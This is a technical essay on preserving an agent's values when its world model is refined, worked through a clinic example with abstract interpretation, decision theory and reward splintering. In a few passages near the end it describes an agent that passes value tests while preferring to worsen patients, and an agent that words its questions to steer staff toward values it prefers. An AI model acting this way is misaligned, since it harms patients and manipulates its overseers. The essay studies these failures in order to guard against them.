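Refining the coarse model can settle an unsettled state but can never reverse a settled one. To prove this, let $c$ be a coarse state and $m$ one of the states it splits into in some middle model. Let $B_c$ and $B_m$ be the sets of finest states that belong to each. Every finest state that belongs to $m$ also belongs to $c$, so $B_m \subseteq B_c$. If $c$ is surely good, then $B_c \subseteq G$, so $B_m \subseteq G$ and $m$ is surely good. If $c$ is surely bad, then $B_c$ has no member in $G$, so neither does $B_m$, and $m$ is surely bad. No state can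 be both, because refinement maps cover every coarse state, so $B_m$ is never empty.

The covering condition is essential because without it a block can be empty. Suppose the old model has a state "possessed by a demon" and nothing in the new model corresponds to it. Then it is vacuously true that all members of the state's block are in $G$ and that none are, so the state counts as both surely good and surely bad.

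By the theorem, splitting a state does no harm, but it doesn't always help. For example, dividing "ill" by the patient's eye colour gives two states that are both unsettled, since each still includes mild and severe cases.

### Intervals for utilities

For goals with degrees, a coarse state can have an interval of utilities. Wachter and Zhang (2010), in *Best Probabilistic Transformers*, worked out a version for probabilities. They use one abstraction map that gives each block the lowest value in it and another that gives it the highest. The concretisation map is the same for both and copies a block's value to every state in the block. For a function $w$ on fine states and a function $v$ on coarse states, the upper bounds form a Galois connection because

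$$\max_{q(s)=c} w(s) \le v(c) \ \text{for all } c \quad \iff \quad w(s) \le v(q(s)) \ \text{for all } s.$$

The same argument works for lower bounds with the order reversed, because a larger lower bound is more precise. It doesn't require the values to be probabilities, so it also covers utilities in any finite model.

Suppose the clinic's staff value a patient who is well without drugs at 12 and one who is well on drugs at 8, and value mild illness at 3 and severe illness at −1. With the shares given earlier, the averages are still 10 for "well" and 2 for "ill". The coarse states get the intervals [8, 12] for "well", [5, 5] for "under observation" and [−1, 3] for "ill". If the agent now splits only "ill", the two new states get [3, 3] and [−1, −1], and "well" keeps [8, 12]. Refining a model never widens an interval, because the values in each part of a block lie within the range of the whole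 block.

If two intervals do not overlap, the coarse model determines the ranking. All of [8, 12] lies above all of [−1, 3], so every well patient ranks above every ill one, however finely a later model divides them. The more extreme utilities considered earlier have the same averages but give [1, 19] and [−4, 4], which overlap, so the coarse model does not determine the ranking.

The coarse model can determine the best choice even when it only gives bounds on the utilities. The treatment above leaves a patient well with probability 0.2 and ill otherwise, so its expected utility is at least $0.2 \times 8 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 0.8$ and at most $0.2 \times 12 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.8$. Keeping the patient under observation has utility 5, so the agent should do that, whatever mix of fine states the treatment leads to. With the extreme utilities, the treatment's range is −3 to 7, so the coarse model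 doesn't determine which choice is better.

The equivalence above fails if the average replaces the maximum, because an average of 10 is at most 10 even though one of the states behind it has utility 12. The concretisation map copies a coarse utility to each new state. The copied value is a sound bound if the coarse utility was a minimum or a maximum, but not if it was an average.

### Bounds on plans with many steps

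An agent also has to judge plans whose outcome depends on several actions in a row. Wachter and Zhang study these with Markov decision processes, which are models that give, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. They ask how likely the process is to reach a goal state if someone chooses the actions to make this as likely, or as unlikely, as possible. Their method computes bounds on the answer by repeating three operations:

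1. Copy each block's current value to all the states in the block.
2. Use the detailed model to work out the value of each state one step earlier.
3. Keep the lowest result in each block for the lower bound, or the highest for the upper bound.

In the clinic, a course of treatment cures 0.6 of mild cases and 0.2 of severe ones, so the bounds on an ill patient's probability of a cure after one course are 0.2 and 0.6. If patients who aren't cured stay as ill as they were, the bounds after two courses are $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$ and $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84$. The old three-state model's prediction of 0.75 and the true figure of 0.72 for the clinic's usual mix of patients both lie within these bounds.

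Wachter and Zhang illustrate refinement with a small program that first sets a counter to either 1,000 or 2. In each round, the program lowers the counter by one with probability 0.3 and otherwise stops and fails. It succeeds if the counter reaches zero. The task is to find the probability of success from the better starting value. The first abstraction distinguishes only whether the counter is at least 1, and each refinement separates one more value.

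| Counter values distinguished | Bounds for the block of largest values | Bounds at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0; 1 or more | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| 0; 1; 2 or more | 0 to 0.09 | 0 to 0.09 |
| 0; 1; 2; 3 or more | 0 to 0.027 | exactly 0.09 |

The lower bound in the first row is zero because the abstraction allows the counter to stay at "1 or more" forever. In the last row, the answer at the start is exact, although the block "3 or more" still has a range. Starting from 1,000 gives a probability of at most 0.027, while starting from 2 gives 0.09, so the method can find the answer without computing the first probability more precisely or distinguishing all thousand values.

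Wachter and Zhang also prove that their bounds equal those from game-based abstraction, an earlier method that turns the simplified process into a game in which one player decides which state in the block is the real one and the other chooses the action. Wachter and Zhang show that no sound method of this kind can get tighter bounds from the same blocks.

These bounds assume that whoever chooses the action can see the detailed state. Suppose the clinic has a drug that cures mild cases with probability 0.6 and severe ones with probability 0.2, and an operation that cures mild cases with probability 0.3 and severe ones with probability 0.5. A doctor who can tell the cases apart gives the drug for mild cases and operates on severe ones, so the chance of a cure is between 0.5 and 0.6. An agent using the coarse model sees only "ill". The drug guarantees it a 0.2 chance of a cure and the operation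 0.3, so the best it can guarantee is 0.3, rather than the doctor's 0.5.

Parallel abstraction, a second method in the paper, gives this lower figure. Wachter and Zhang introduced it because it handles each command of a program separately and so takes less computation. To find a lower bound on the best chance of success, it takes the worst state for each action and then picks the best action. An agent that can't tell the states in a block apart faces the same problem. The tighter game-based bound is the right one for judging what an agent can achieve after it adopts the fine model, but the looser bound is safer for judging what it can guarantee before then.

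In tests on network protocols and other programs, Wachter and Zhang compared their tool PASS 2.0 with its predecessor on eight problems. PASS 2.0 brought the two bounds to within a millionth of each other on all eight. The older version returned a lower bound of zero on four of them. They left rewards to future work, and utilities collected along the way would count as rewards.

### When the coarse model loses nothing

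Write $f$ for one step of the detailed model, taking each set of possible states to the set of states that could follow. The best step available to the coarse model is $\alpha \circ f \circ \gamma$, which translates a coarse description into detailed terms, takes the step and simplifies the result. This is always sound. It is also complete if simplifying first makes no difference to the answer, so that

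$$\alpha(f(S)) = \alpha(f(\gamma(\alpha(S)))) \quad \text{for every } S.$$

*Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis as complete if it introduces no imprecision, and also studies partial completeness, which permits a limited loss. It uses the example of a program that subtracts 1 from a positive whole number and adds 1 to any other. Starting from {0, 3}, one step leads to {1, 2}. An analyser that keeps only intervals starts from the interval from 0 to 3, and one step takes it to the interval from 0 to 2. This includes 0, which the program cannot reach in one step from {0, 3}, so the analysis of a single step is incomplete. But if the program may repeat the step any number of times, the numbers it can reach depend only on the smallest and largest starting values. The interval keeps both, so the analysis of the repeated program is complete.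 A coarse model can therefore lose precision about a single step without losing any about what repeated steps can reach.

For the clinic's sets of states, a single step is complete exactly when all the states in a block can lead to the same blocks. This is the transition test with possibilities in place of probabilities. Passing the full transition test gives a stronger result, because all the states in a block then have the same value after the second operation above, so the lowest and highest results are equal. The range from 0.2 to 0.6 for an ill patient measures how badly the clinic's split failed the test.

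Passing the transition test isn't enough if the goal depends on details that the coarse model omits. Suppose every patient responds to treatment in the same way, but some prefer dying at home to living in hospital. A coarse model that leaves out these preferences could predict perfectly which block each treatment leads to, but the agent still wouldn't know which treatment to choose. Wachter and Zhang avoid this problem by assuming that the goal states form whole blocks, so the coarse model can express the goal.

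### Returning a block or a representative

Like $\gamma$, an embedding map $e$ goes from coarse states to fine ones, but it maps each coarse state to a single fine state in its block. Because most ill patients are mild cases, $e$ might send "ill" to "mildly ill", whereas $\gamma$ returns both kinds of illness.

An embedding map is useful when someone needs a specific case, for example to run a simulation or show the staff a typical patient. It satisfies $q(e(c)) = c$, so translating the representative back to the coarse model returns the original state. But it is not the concretisation map of a Galois connection with $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ maps a severely ill patient to "ill", and the representative of "ill" does not include that patient. A plan that is safe for the representative may therefore be unsafe for others in the block. With the milder utilities above, the representative has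 utility 3 and a severely ill patient has −1, so an agent that tests its plans only on representatives would miss the worst outcome.

The opposite problem affects $\gamma$, which includes every state in the block, however rare, so one dreadful case in a million makes the lower bound dreadful. An agent that acted only on lower bounds might refuse every treatment. Weighting states by their probability within the block can correct this, but the agent then relies on an average and loses the guarantee for individual cases.

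### An agent starts from the other end

Program analysts start with a detailed description and choose a simpler one. Because they can read the program, they can compute $\alpha$ of whatever it does. But an agent that improves its world model starts with the simple description. In the clinic example, the intervals came from numbers such as 12 and 8, but the staff had supplied only 10, 5 and 2.

Going from coarse to fine, the agent can use only $\gamma$, which bounds the new utilities but doesn't determine them. How tight the bounds are depends on what the staff said. If they said that every well patient is worth between 8 and 12, each of the two new "well" states must have a utility in that range. If they added that the average is 10, the two states, with equal shares, must be worth $10 + t$ and $10 - t$ for some $t$ between −2 and 2, but the agent doesn't know $t$ or even its sign.

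One branch of program analysis begins with a coarse description and refines it. In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a tool starts with a few properties and marks each one as true, false or unknown in every abstract state. If it finds a path to a state that might be bad, it checks whether the path is real. If the path isn't real, the tool adds a property that rules it out and starts again. König, Rensink and colleagues (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems*, apply this to a rule that adds elements to the end of a list, where an error would be an element marked as last that also has a successor. The first suspicious path was real, because they had forgotten to exclude lists whose last element had two markers. After they corrected this, the next suspicious path was not real. They added one property, and the method proved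 that the error could never occur, however many elements the rule added.

The clinic's agent can't copy the step that checks whether a path is real, because that step uses the exact rules of the detailed system. For utilities, the nearest substitute is to ask the staff whether a state the agent has marked as unsettled is good or bad. The staff have limited time, so the order of the questions matters. Wachter and Zhang refine a block when its lower and upper bounds differ and come from different choices. The equivalent for the clinic is to ask about "well on drugs" only if the answer could change a treatment. With the intervals [8, 12] and [−1, 3], the answer made no difference to whether the agent kept its patient under observation.

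A more basic difficulty is that the intervals may not bound anything that already exists. A program behaves the same way whether or not anyone has analysed it, so an interval for one of its variables is right or wrong from the start. The proof that refinement never reverses a settled state likewise assumed that the set $G$ was already fixed at the finest level. The staff, however, may not already have a view about states they have never imagined. Mahtani and Bradley disagree about a similar question, whether people have attitudes to possibilities before they think of them. If the staff have no view yet, calling every well patient surely good is a promise about how they will judge the cases that a later model distinguishes, and they could break it.

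Engineers who apply abstract interpretation to models of physical systems face a milder version of this. Jarus, Sedigh Sarvestani and Hurson (2019), in *Formalizing Cyber–Physical System Model Transformation via Abstract Interpretation*, derive models of systems such as power grids from a list of properties the system must have. They prove that correct properties always lead to correct models, and that a model may drop a constraint but never contradict one. But they have to assume that the designer has already determined which properties are correct.

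In program analysis, it is a theorem that refinement never reverses a settled judgement. When an agent improves its model, someone has to impose this as a requirement on the new utilities. The staff may have good reason to lift that requirement. Suppose they declare every well patient surely good, and the new model then reveals that some of the patients they counted as well are free of symptoms only because they are permanently sedated. If the staff now call that state bad, the old bound was unsound, and the new model has not corrupted their values. They should withdraw the bound before the agent uses it to translate anything else.

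## Four tests of value preservation along a refinement

We can't check whether a refinement reverses a settled judgement until we specify what the judgement was. When the clinic's staff gave "well" a utility of 10, they might have meant that every well patient has utility 10, that well patients average 10, or only that being well is better than being under observation. Each reading leads to a different test of the new utility function.

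Let $U_0$ be the coarse utility function, $U_1$ the fine one and $q$ the refinement map.

1. Exact test: every fine state keeps the utility of its coarse state, so $U_1(s) = U_0(q(s))$.
2. Order test: if $U_0(c) > U_0(c')$, every state in the block of $c$ has a higher fine utility than every state in the block of $c'$.
3. Average test: the utility of a coarse state is the mean of the fine utilities in its block, weighted by their shares of the block.
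4. Interval test: every fine utility lies within bounds that the staff declared for its coarse state before the split.

With $P_1(s \mid c)$ for the share of the block of $c$ that is in state $s$, the average test requires

$$U_0(c) = \sum_{q(s)=c} P_1(s \mid c)\, U_1(s).$$

Armstrong's name for a reward function that passes the exact test is a refactoring of the old one.

Suppose the staff declared bounds of 8 to 12 for "well", exactly 5 for "under observation" and −4 to 4 for "ill". The table gives the results for five candidate functions and lists their utilities in this order: well without drugs, well on drugs, under observation, mildly ill, severely ill.

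| Candidate | Fine utilities | Exact | Order | Average | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 5, 2, 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B | 12, 8, 5, 4, −4 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| C | 17, 3, 5, 4, −4 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| D | 100, 9, 5, 4, −4 | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| E | 12, 12, 5, 2, 2 | fail | pass | fail | pass |

C fails the order test because it ranks a well patient on drugs (3) below a mildly ill patient (4). D ranks every well patient above every patient under observation, but its average for "well" is 54.5.

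A function that passes the exact test also passes the order and average tests, and it passes the interval test if the old utilities lie within the declared bounds. In the clinic, any function that passes the interval test also passes the order test, because the three intervals don't overlap. If the bounds for "well" were 4 to 12, an agent could pass the interval test while valuing a well patient at 4.5, below one under observation.

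No other implications hold between single tests. C passes the average test but fails the order and interval tests, D passes the order test but fails the average and interval tests, and E passes the order and interval tests but fails the average test. A refinement can also pass both the order and average tests and still fail the interval test, as with the utilities 14, 6, 5, 4 and −4.

The checker has to fix the scale before running any test except the order test. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes none of the agent's choices. Doubling A gives 20, 20, 10, 4 and 4, which fails three tests although the agent behaves as before. Two reference values are enough to fix the scale. If the checker rescales D and E so that "well" averages 10 and "under observation" is 5, the average for "ill" is about 4.7 for D and 2.9 for E, so both still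 fail the average test.

### Rankings and gambles

The earlier treatment, which leaves a patient well with probability 0.2 and ill otherwise, was worth 3.6, compared with 5 for observation. Under D, the "well" states average 54.5 and the "ill" states still average 2, so the treatment is worth $0.2 \times 54.5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 12.5$. The agent now chooses the treatment, even though D ranks the coarse states exactly as the staff did and passes the order test.

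As long as the mix of patients within each block stays the same, an agent that passes the order test will always prefer to move probability from "ill" to "under observation" or from there to "well". But the risk of illness it will accept for a chance of recovery can change. Under the old utilities, the agent is indifferent between observation and a gamble that leaves the patient well with probability $p$ and ill otherwise when $10p + 2(1-p) = 5$, which gives $p = 0.375$. This figure doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities. Under D it falls to about 0.057.

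Under E it falls to 0.3, so even this mild-looking candidate reverses some choices. For example, a treatment that succeeds one time in three has an old expected utility of about 4.7 and a new one of about 5.3. The interval test's declared bounds determine the choice only at extreme values of $p$. For any utilities within those bounds, the agent will choose observation if $p$ is below 1/8 and the gamble if $p$ is above 3/4.

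It might seem that a stronger order test could close this gap. Suppose the checker required that whenever the old function preferred one gamble to another, the new one must agree for every fine case of each outcome. Take any fine state $x$ in "well" and any $y$ in "ill", and write $o$ for "under observation". The gamble must beat observation whenever $p$ is above 3/8 and lose whenever it is below, so at $p = 3/8$ the two must be equal:

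$$\tfrac{3}{8}\,U_1(x) + \tfrac{5}{8}\,U_1(y) = U_1(o).$$

The equation must hold for every choice of $x$ and $y$, so it must stay true when one well state replaces another. This requires all the well states to have the same utility, and likewise all the ill states. The new function therefore gives each state the old utility of its block, up to a possible change of scale. So an order test that must hold for every gamble in every case is equivalent to the exact test.

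Protecting gambles on average is easier. If the shares within each block stay the same, every gamble over coarse states keeps its old expected utility under a function that passes the average test. The treatment's expected utility under C is therefore still 3.6, even though C assigns a higher utility to a mildly ill patient than to a well patient on drugs.

### Why a coarse utility should be an average

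The average test follows from the axioms of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. Most decision theories keep acts separate from states of the world. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey's theory instead starts from propositions, which can be about the weather or the agent's own acts. Every proposition the agent considers possible has a probability and a utility.

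The relevant axiom is averaging. Suppose $A$ and $B$ can't both be true. If an agent prefers $A$ to $B$, it must rank "$A$ or $B$" strictly between them. If it is indifferent between $A$ and $B$, it must also be indifferent between either of them and "$A$ or $B$". Bolker (1998), in a talk on Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, gives the standard example of such a ranking, which orders sets by the expected value of some function.

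Averaging by itself requires only that the coarse utility lie between the fine ones. D meets this weaker condition, since 10 lies between 9 and 100. E doesn't, because no mixture of two states worth 12 can be worth 10. To get from rankings to numbers, the theory needs further axioms, which London and Mohseni set out. One of them, impartiality, identifies propositions that the agent considers equally probable. If two equally good propositions remain equally good when each is joined by "or" to a third proposition of different value, the agent must give them equal probability. With these axioms in place, the utility of "$A$ or $B$" for incompatible propositions is

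$$U(A \lor B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

For the ill patients under B, this gives $(0.15 \times 4 + 0.05 \times (-4))/0.2 = 2$, as the average test requires.

A consequence is partition invariance, which means that the agent can work out an act's utility from any division of the possibilities and get the same answer. For an act $A$ and a division into cases $S_i$,

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\, U(A \land S_i).$$

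If $S_i$ is split into smaller cases $T_{ij}$, averaging replaces $U(A \land S_i)$ with the sum of $P(T_{ij} \mid A \land S_i)\,U(A \land T_{ij})$ over $j$. Multiplying $P(S_i \mid A)$ by $P(T_{ij} \mid A \land S_i)$ gives $P(T_{ij} \mid A)$, so the total is the same formula applied to the smaller cases. Describing a treatment's outcomes in more detail therefore can't, by itself, make the treatment better or worse.

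This guarantee is stronger than the average test because the formula uses the utility of $A \land S_i$ rather than $S_i$ alone. In Jeffrey's theory, "ill after a failed course of treatment" can have a different utility from "ill", but the clinic's coarse function gives both the same number.

The difference can reverse a choice. The course described earlier cures 60% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, which is half of the clinic's ill patients. Suppose everyone it cures has to stay on drugs. The coarse function values the course at $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$, so the agent prefers it to observation. But of every hundred ill patients, the course leaves 50 well on drugs, 30 mildly ill and 20 severely ill. Under B its expected utility is

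$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times (-4) = 4.4,$$

so the agent now prefers observation. B passes every test but the exact one. The averages of 10 and 2 were correct for the clinic's usual mix of patients, but the course produces a different mix.

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage studied the same problem while asking when a person may reason about one decision in isolation. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) calls the simplified problem a small world and the complete one the grand world. A small world ignores some distinctions between states but leaves no states out. For someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" describes a single state. It covers 2,048 states of the whole dozen, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs. A small world is therefore a coarse model whose states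 are blocks of grand-world states.

The outcomes in a small world are coarse too. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. In the small world these are three certain outcomes, but the convertible will be worth its drawbacks only if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm place that he hopes for. A prize in the small world is therefore a gamble in the grand world, and its utility is an average over the grand-world outcomes it could lead to.

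Savage calls a small world a microcosm if it satisfies his seven postulates of rational choice and its probabilities and utilities agree with those of the grand world. If it satisfies the postulates but its numbers may be wrong, it is a pseudo-microcosm. Savage found, somewhat to his surprise, that valuing each prize at its grand-world average always gives a correct utility function for a pseudo-microcosm. The probabilities are what can go wrong. They are right exactly when, for any two prizes $f$ and $f'$ and any small-world event $B$ with positive probability,

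$$E(f - f' \mid B) = E(f - f').$$

In words, how much better one prize is than another must not depend on what happens in the small world.

Jones's case shows how this can fail. Suppose the holiday has a probability of 0.5, and the convertible is worth 3 to him if he gets the holiday and 1 if he doesn't, so 2 on average. Winning nothing is worth 0. A ticket that pays out the convertible only if the holiday happens is worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, and one that pays out only if the holiday falls through is worth $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. An observer who assumes that the convertible is always worth 2 will conclude from his bets that he gives the holiday a probability of 0.75 and its falling through a probability of 0.25. These probabilities sum to 1, so the bets are consistent with each other, and an observer who sees only the small world can't detect the mistake.

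Savage points out that prizes satisfy the condition automatically if each has the same value in every grand-world state. The exact test ensures this for the clinic, since it gives all states in a block the same utility. Under A, the course of treatment is still worth 6, whichever patients it cures.

Savage thought a pseudo-microcosm was unlikely to mislead anyone in practice. But he could not find a way to verify the condition without taking the grand world "much too seriously", and he considered this "ground for caution". *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) gives more reason for caution. Savage's axioms make maximising expected utility optimal within a small world only if the gambles in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. Without that assumption, the axioms lead to a nonlinear rule.

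Unlike Savage's decision maker, someone who checks a refinement has the fine model, so they can compute the mix of patients that each treatment leaves in each block and see whether the old averages still apply. The average test should therefore come with a list of the treatments checked this way.

### Expecting values to change

The average test compares the old utility with the one successor that the agent ended up with. London and Mohseni's refinement reflection principle applies earlier, when the agent doesn't yet know how its utilities will turn out. For an act $A$ that the agent is about to split into $k$ more specific acts, the principle requires

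$$U_0(A) = E[U_1(A)] = E\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^k p_i u_i}{\sum_{i=1}^k p_i}\right],$$

where $u_i$ and $p_i$ are the utility and probability that the agent will give to the $i$-th specific act after thinking about it. The fraction averages over the parts of the act, as in Jeffrey's theory, and the expectation $E$ averages over the different conclusions that the agent might reach.

The same requirement for states would allow E. If the staff think reflection is equally likely to raise the utility of "well" to 12 or lower it to 8, their present value of 10 satisfies the principle, and 12 is one of the two results they anticipated. The principle also lets the total probability of $A$ change, as long as the agent doesn't expect it to move in a particular direction, so it can apply to changes that fail the sum test. London and Mohseni add that their model satisfies Steele and Stefánsson's principle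 that agents should not expect their preference rankings to change. That principle is similar to the order test, but it concerns the changes an agent expects.

Because the principle is this flexible, a single result can't show whether it was followed. E is a normal outcome if the staff thought 12 and 8 equally likely, but a violation if they were certain of 12 all along and still reported 10. Checking the principle requires either forecasts the staff wrote down before the split or enough splits to show whether utilities tend to move in one direction.

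London and Mohseni use the principle to prove that refining one's values is worthwhile. Suppose an agent splits its best act $A$ into two versions with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, and write $w$ for the share of $A$ that the first version makes up. Before the split, the agent's best option was worth the expected value of $w u_1 + (1-w) u_2$. Afterwards it can choose the better version, or another act if that is better still. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and it is strictly above if the numbers differ and both weights are positive, so

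$$E[\max(u_1, u_2)] > E[w u_1 + (1-w) u_2] = U_0(A).$$

For example, a treatment with utility 6 might be available at home or in hospital. The staff expect one version to be worth 8 and the other 4, but they don't yet know which. With equal shares the average is 6, but once they know which version is better they can choose it and get 8. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and at first see no advantage in sharing it over fighting for it. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Share the orange" splits into one act that is better for both than they had thought and another that is worse, and they can pick the better one.

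The proof relies on several assumptions besides the reflection principle:

- The agent's uncertainty about the new utilities is spread continuously over the possible values, so the chance of an exact tie is zero.
- The decision to think about an act is not itself evidence about anything.
- Thinking is free. London and Mohseni also treat the case of a fixed cost per refinement with steadily shrinking gains, where the agent should continue for as long as the next gain covers the cost.
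- The agent can choose between the specific acts.

The last assumption limits what the theorem implies for world models. The staff can choose between home and hospital, but not whether an ill patient is mildly or severely ill. Splitting "ill" helps them only if they can find out which kind of patient they have and treat the two differently.

The gain also depends on which of the agent's utilities measure it. Suppose a fault in the agent's software will add 2 to the utility of treatment at home and subtract 2 from that of treatment in hospital, or do the reverse, with equal probability. The agent expects the later utility of each version to average 6, which is its present utility, so it satisfies the reflection principle. It expects to get 8 by its later utilities, but both versions are still worth 6 by its present ones, so by those it gains nothing. (Replacing the 2 with a random amount from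 a continuous range also satisfies the assumption about ties.) London and Mohseni mean reflection that makes an agent's existing commitments more precise, but the formal principle doesn't distinguish this from a fault. An agent should count the gain as real only if it has reason to think its later utilities will be better informed than its present ones.

### Passing a test at every step

An agent that refines its model repeatedly needs to know whether passing a test at each step means passing it overall. As before, $q_1$ maps the middle model to the oldest, and $q_2$ maps the newest to the middle. If both steps pass the exact test, then $U_2(t) = U_1(q_2(t)) = U_0(q_1(q_2(t)))$ for every state $t$ in the newest model, so the change from the oldest model to the newest passes too.

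The order test also composes. If the oldest function ranks $c$ above $c'$, the middle one ranks every part of $c$ above every part of $c'$, and the newest one does the same for the parts of those parts. For the average test, substituting the second average into the first gives

$$U_0(c) = \sum_{q_1(s)=c} P(s \mid c) \sum_{q_2(t)=s} P(t \mid s)\, U_2(t) = \sum_{q_1(q_2(t))=c} P(t \mid c)\, U_2(t).$$

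The last step requires the probabilities of the parts to add up, so each refinement must also pass the sum test. The reflection principle composes for a similar reason, since an agent's expectation of what it will later expect equals what it expects now.

The interval test composes only if each new set of bounds lies inside the old one. Suppose the original bounds are 8 to 12 and the agent values "well on drugs" at 8. The staff then declare bounds of 6 to 10 for that state, and a later split gives some of these patients a utility of 6. Both steps pass, but 6 is outside the original bounds. To avoid this, the checker can keep the original bounds and test every later function against them.

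All this assumes that every step passes its test exactly and that the checker uses the same test each time. If one step passes only the order test and the next passes only the average test, the whole change may fail both.

### Whether the agent may care about new distinctions

When the new model is a pure refinement, only one function passes the exact test, so the agent has no discretion. Every treatment whose results the coarse model predicted correctly keeps its old utility, however the treatment sorts patients within the blocks. Someone who distrusts the agent's judgement about values has good reason to insist on this test.

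But copying a utility is also a value judgement. It implies that lifelong medication is no burden, which the staff never decided. The exact test also prevents an agent's values from responding to new facts, so the agent could not come to prefer mild illness to severe illness, which nobody in the clinic would accept. And it removes all the benefit shown by London and Mohseni's theorem, which applies only when $u_1$ and $u_2$ differ.

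The looser tests avoid this, but they leave too much open. In the clinic, the functions that pass the average test with "under observation" at 5 have the form

$$10 + t,\quad 10 - t,\quad 5,\quad 2 + s,\quad 2 - 3s,$$

where $t$ and $s$ can be any numbers. Adding the order test limits $t$ to values between −5 and 5 and $s$ to values between −1 and 3. Adding the declared bounds narrows this to $-2 \le t \le 2$ and $-\tfrac{2}{3} \le s \le 2$. B is one corner of this range, with $t = s = 2$. But $t = 2$ and $s = -0.5$ are also allowed, which gives mild illness a utility of 1.5 and severe illness 3.5. An agent with these utilities would try to make its mildly ill patients worse, and it would pass all three tests.

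A defender of the looser tests can reply that they are only meant to exclude bad successors, and that somebody else should choose among the rest. This is reasonable as long as somebody else makes that choice. If the agent makes it, we can infer little from its passing three tests about what it will do to patients within a block.

Armstrong's work on reward splintering shows that the exact test can leave the same kind of choice open when the new model includes situations the old one didn't cover. In one of his examples, an AI learns to sort red cubes from blue eggs, and its reward is the number of red objects. Its new model also records shape. Since every red object in training was a cube, the AI could go on counting red objects or switch to counting cubes. Both are refactorings of the old reward, and so is any weighted average of the two. These rewards differ only when the AI encounters a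 blue cube or a red egg.

For Armstrong, a refinement splinters a reward if the reward has no unique natural refactoring. He calls a refactoring natural if, roughly, the new model can express it simply, and he counts two refactorings as different only if they disagree by enough to matter. He admits that these terms are loose, and making them precise requires some measure of simplicity and of disagreement.

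Composing two refactorings gives another refactoring, but the result may not be natural even if both steps were. Suppose the AI first extends its reward from the training objects to objects in general while its model still records only colour. The only natural extension is to keep counting red objects. If it then adds shape to its model, the natural refactoring is again to count red objects. But if it goes straight from the training objects to a model with both colour and shape, counting cubes is just as natural. Taking two steps hides a choice that the training never settled. Armstrong therefore recommends looking for splintering by comparing the newest model directly with the one from training.

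He also proposes a way to measure how much a splintered reward matters. Each candidate function $r$ gets a weight $f(r)$, which is higher if the function is simple and agrees with the rewards that people have already given. Let $m(r)$ be the highest expected value that the agent could achieve if $r$ were its goal. The measure is

$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r) - m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big).$$

Suppose the clinic has an operation that leaves patients well without drugs and a medicine that leaves them well on drugs, and both always work. One candidate assigns these outcomes values of 12 and 8, because medication is a burden. The other assigns them 8 and 12, because operations do lasting harm. With weights of one half each, an agent that knew the right candidate could always achieve 12. The weighted average of the candidates is 10 for both outcomes, so an agent that acts on it gets 10. The measure is therefore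 2, which is also the most value the agent should be willing to give up to learn which candidate is right. If the clinic had only the medicine, both terms would be 10 and the measure would be zero.

This example suggests a way to combine the tests. The weighted average gives 10 to both kinds of well patient, as the exact test requires. Copying the old utility is therefore a sensible provisional answer when nothing favours one candidate over another, and Armstrong's measure shows the loss from keeping that answer. When the loss becomes significant, the agent should ask the staff and replace the copied number with their answer, even though the new function then fails the exact test. The order and interval tests can still set limits that the agent may not cross without asking. But if the agent already has evidence about what the staff would say, as it surely does about mild and severe illness,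 the candidates don't have equal weights, and copying the old utility is a poor guess.

Asking also has a weakness, which Armstrong discusses. An agent that can predict the answers can choose questions that lead to the values it prefers. If it asks the staff whether they would like to spare patients a lifetime of medication, they may well favour the operation, but they may favour the medicine if it asks about sparing patients an operation. The staff would do better to value both outcomes side by side and record the question with the answer.

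## What small errors do to exact refinement

The transition test allows no error. Suppose the clinic has an operation that each patient can have only once, and it cures 90% of one kind of ill patient and 91% of another. The test requires all states in a block to have the same probability of moving into "well", so the two kinds of patient can't share the coarse state "ill", as they could if both rates were 90%. The clinic could hardly tell these two situations apart. If it estimated each rate from 1,000 operations, the estimates for two groups with the same true rate would often differ by a percentage point by chance.

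An agent that learns its probabilities from data will therefore almost never find an exact refinement, even if its old model was nearly perfect. This is the strongest reason to measure distances between models, since a gap of 0.01 then counts as a small difference instead of a failure.

### From exact matching to a distance

Computer scientists met the problem when they tried to shrink large models by merging states. They call two states bisimilar if they have the same immediate utility (or the same label) and the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. This is the transition test, used here to decide which states can be merged. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, call it "too stringent". In their example, only one of four states can have nonzero utility, and two others move to it with probabilities $1-p$ and $1-q$.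 If that utility is zero, all four states are bisimilar. If it is tiny but positive, those two are bisimilar only when $p$ equals $q$, even though merging them would cause almost no error.

A rule that matches states whenever their probabilities differ by at most 0.01 doesn't sort them into blocks, because 0.90 matches 0.91 and 0.91 matches 0.92, but 0.90 doesn't match 0.92. In *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*, Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999) credit Jou and Smolka with noticing this and proposing a metric instead. Their own metric uses a family of functions that score a process's behaviour between 0 and 1. The distance between two processes is the largest difference between their scores on any of these functions, and it is zero exactly when the processes are bisimilar.

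Ferns and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that choose actions and collect utility at every step. Let $g$ be the discount, so that utility collected one step later counts $g$ times as much. Up to a choice of weights, their distance between two states is

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big( |U(s)-U(t)| + g\,K_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big) \Big).$$

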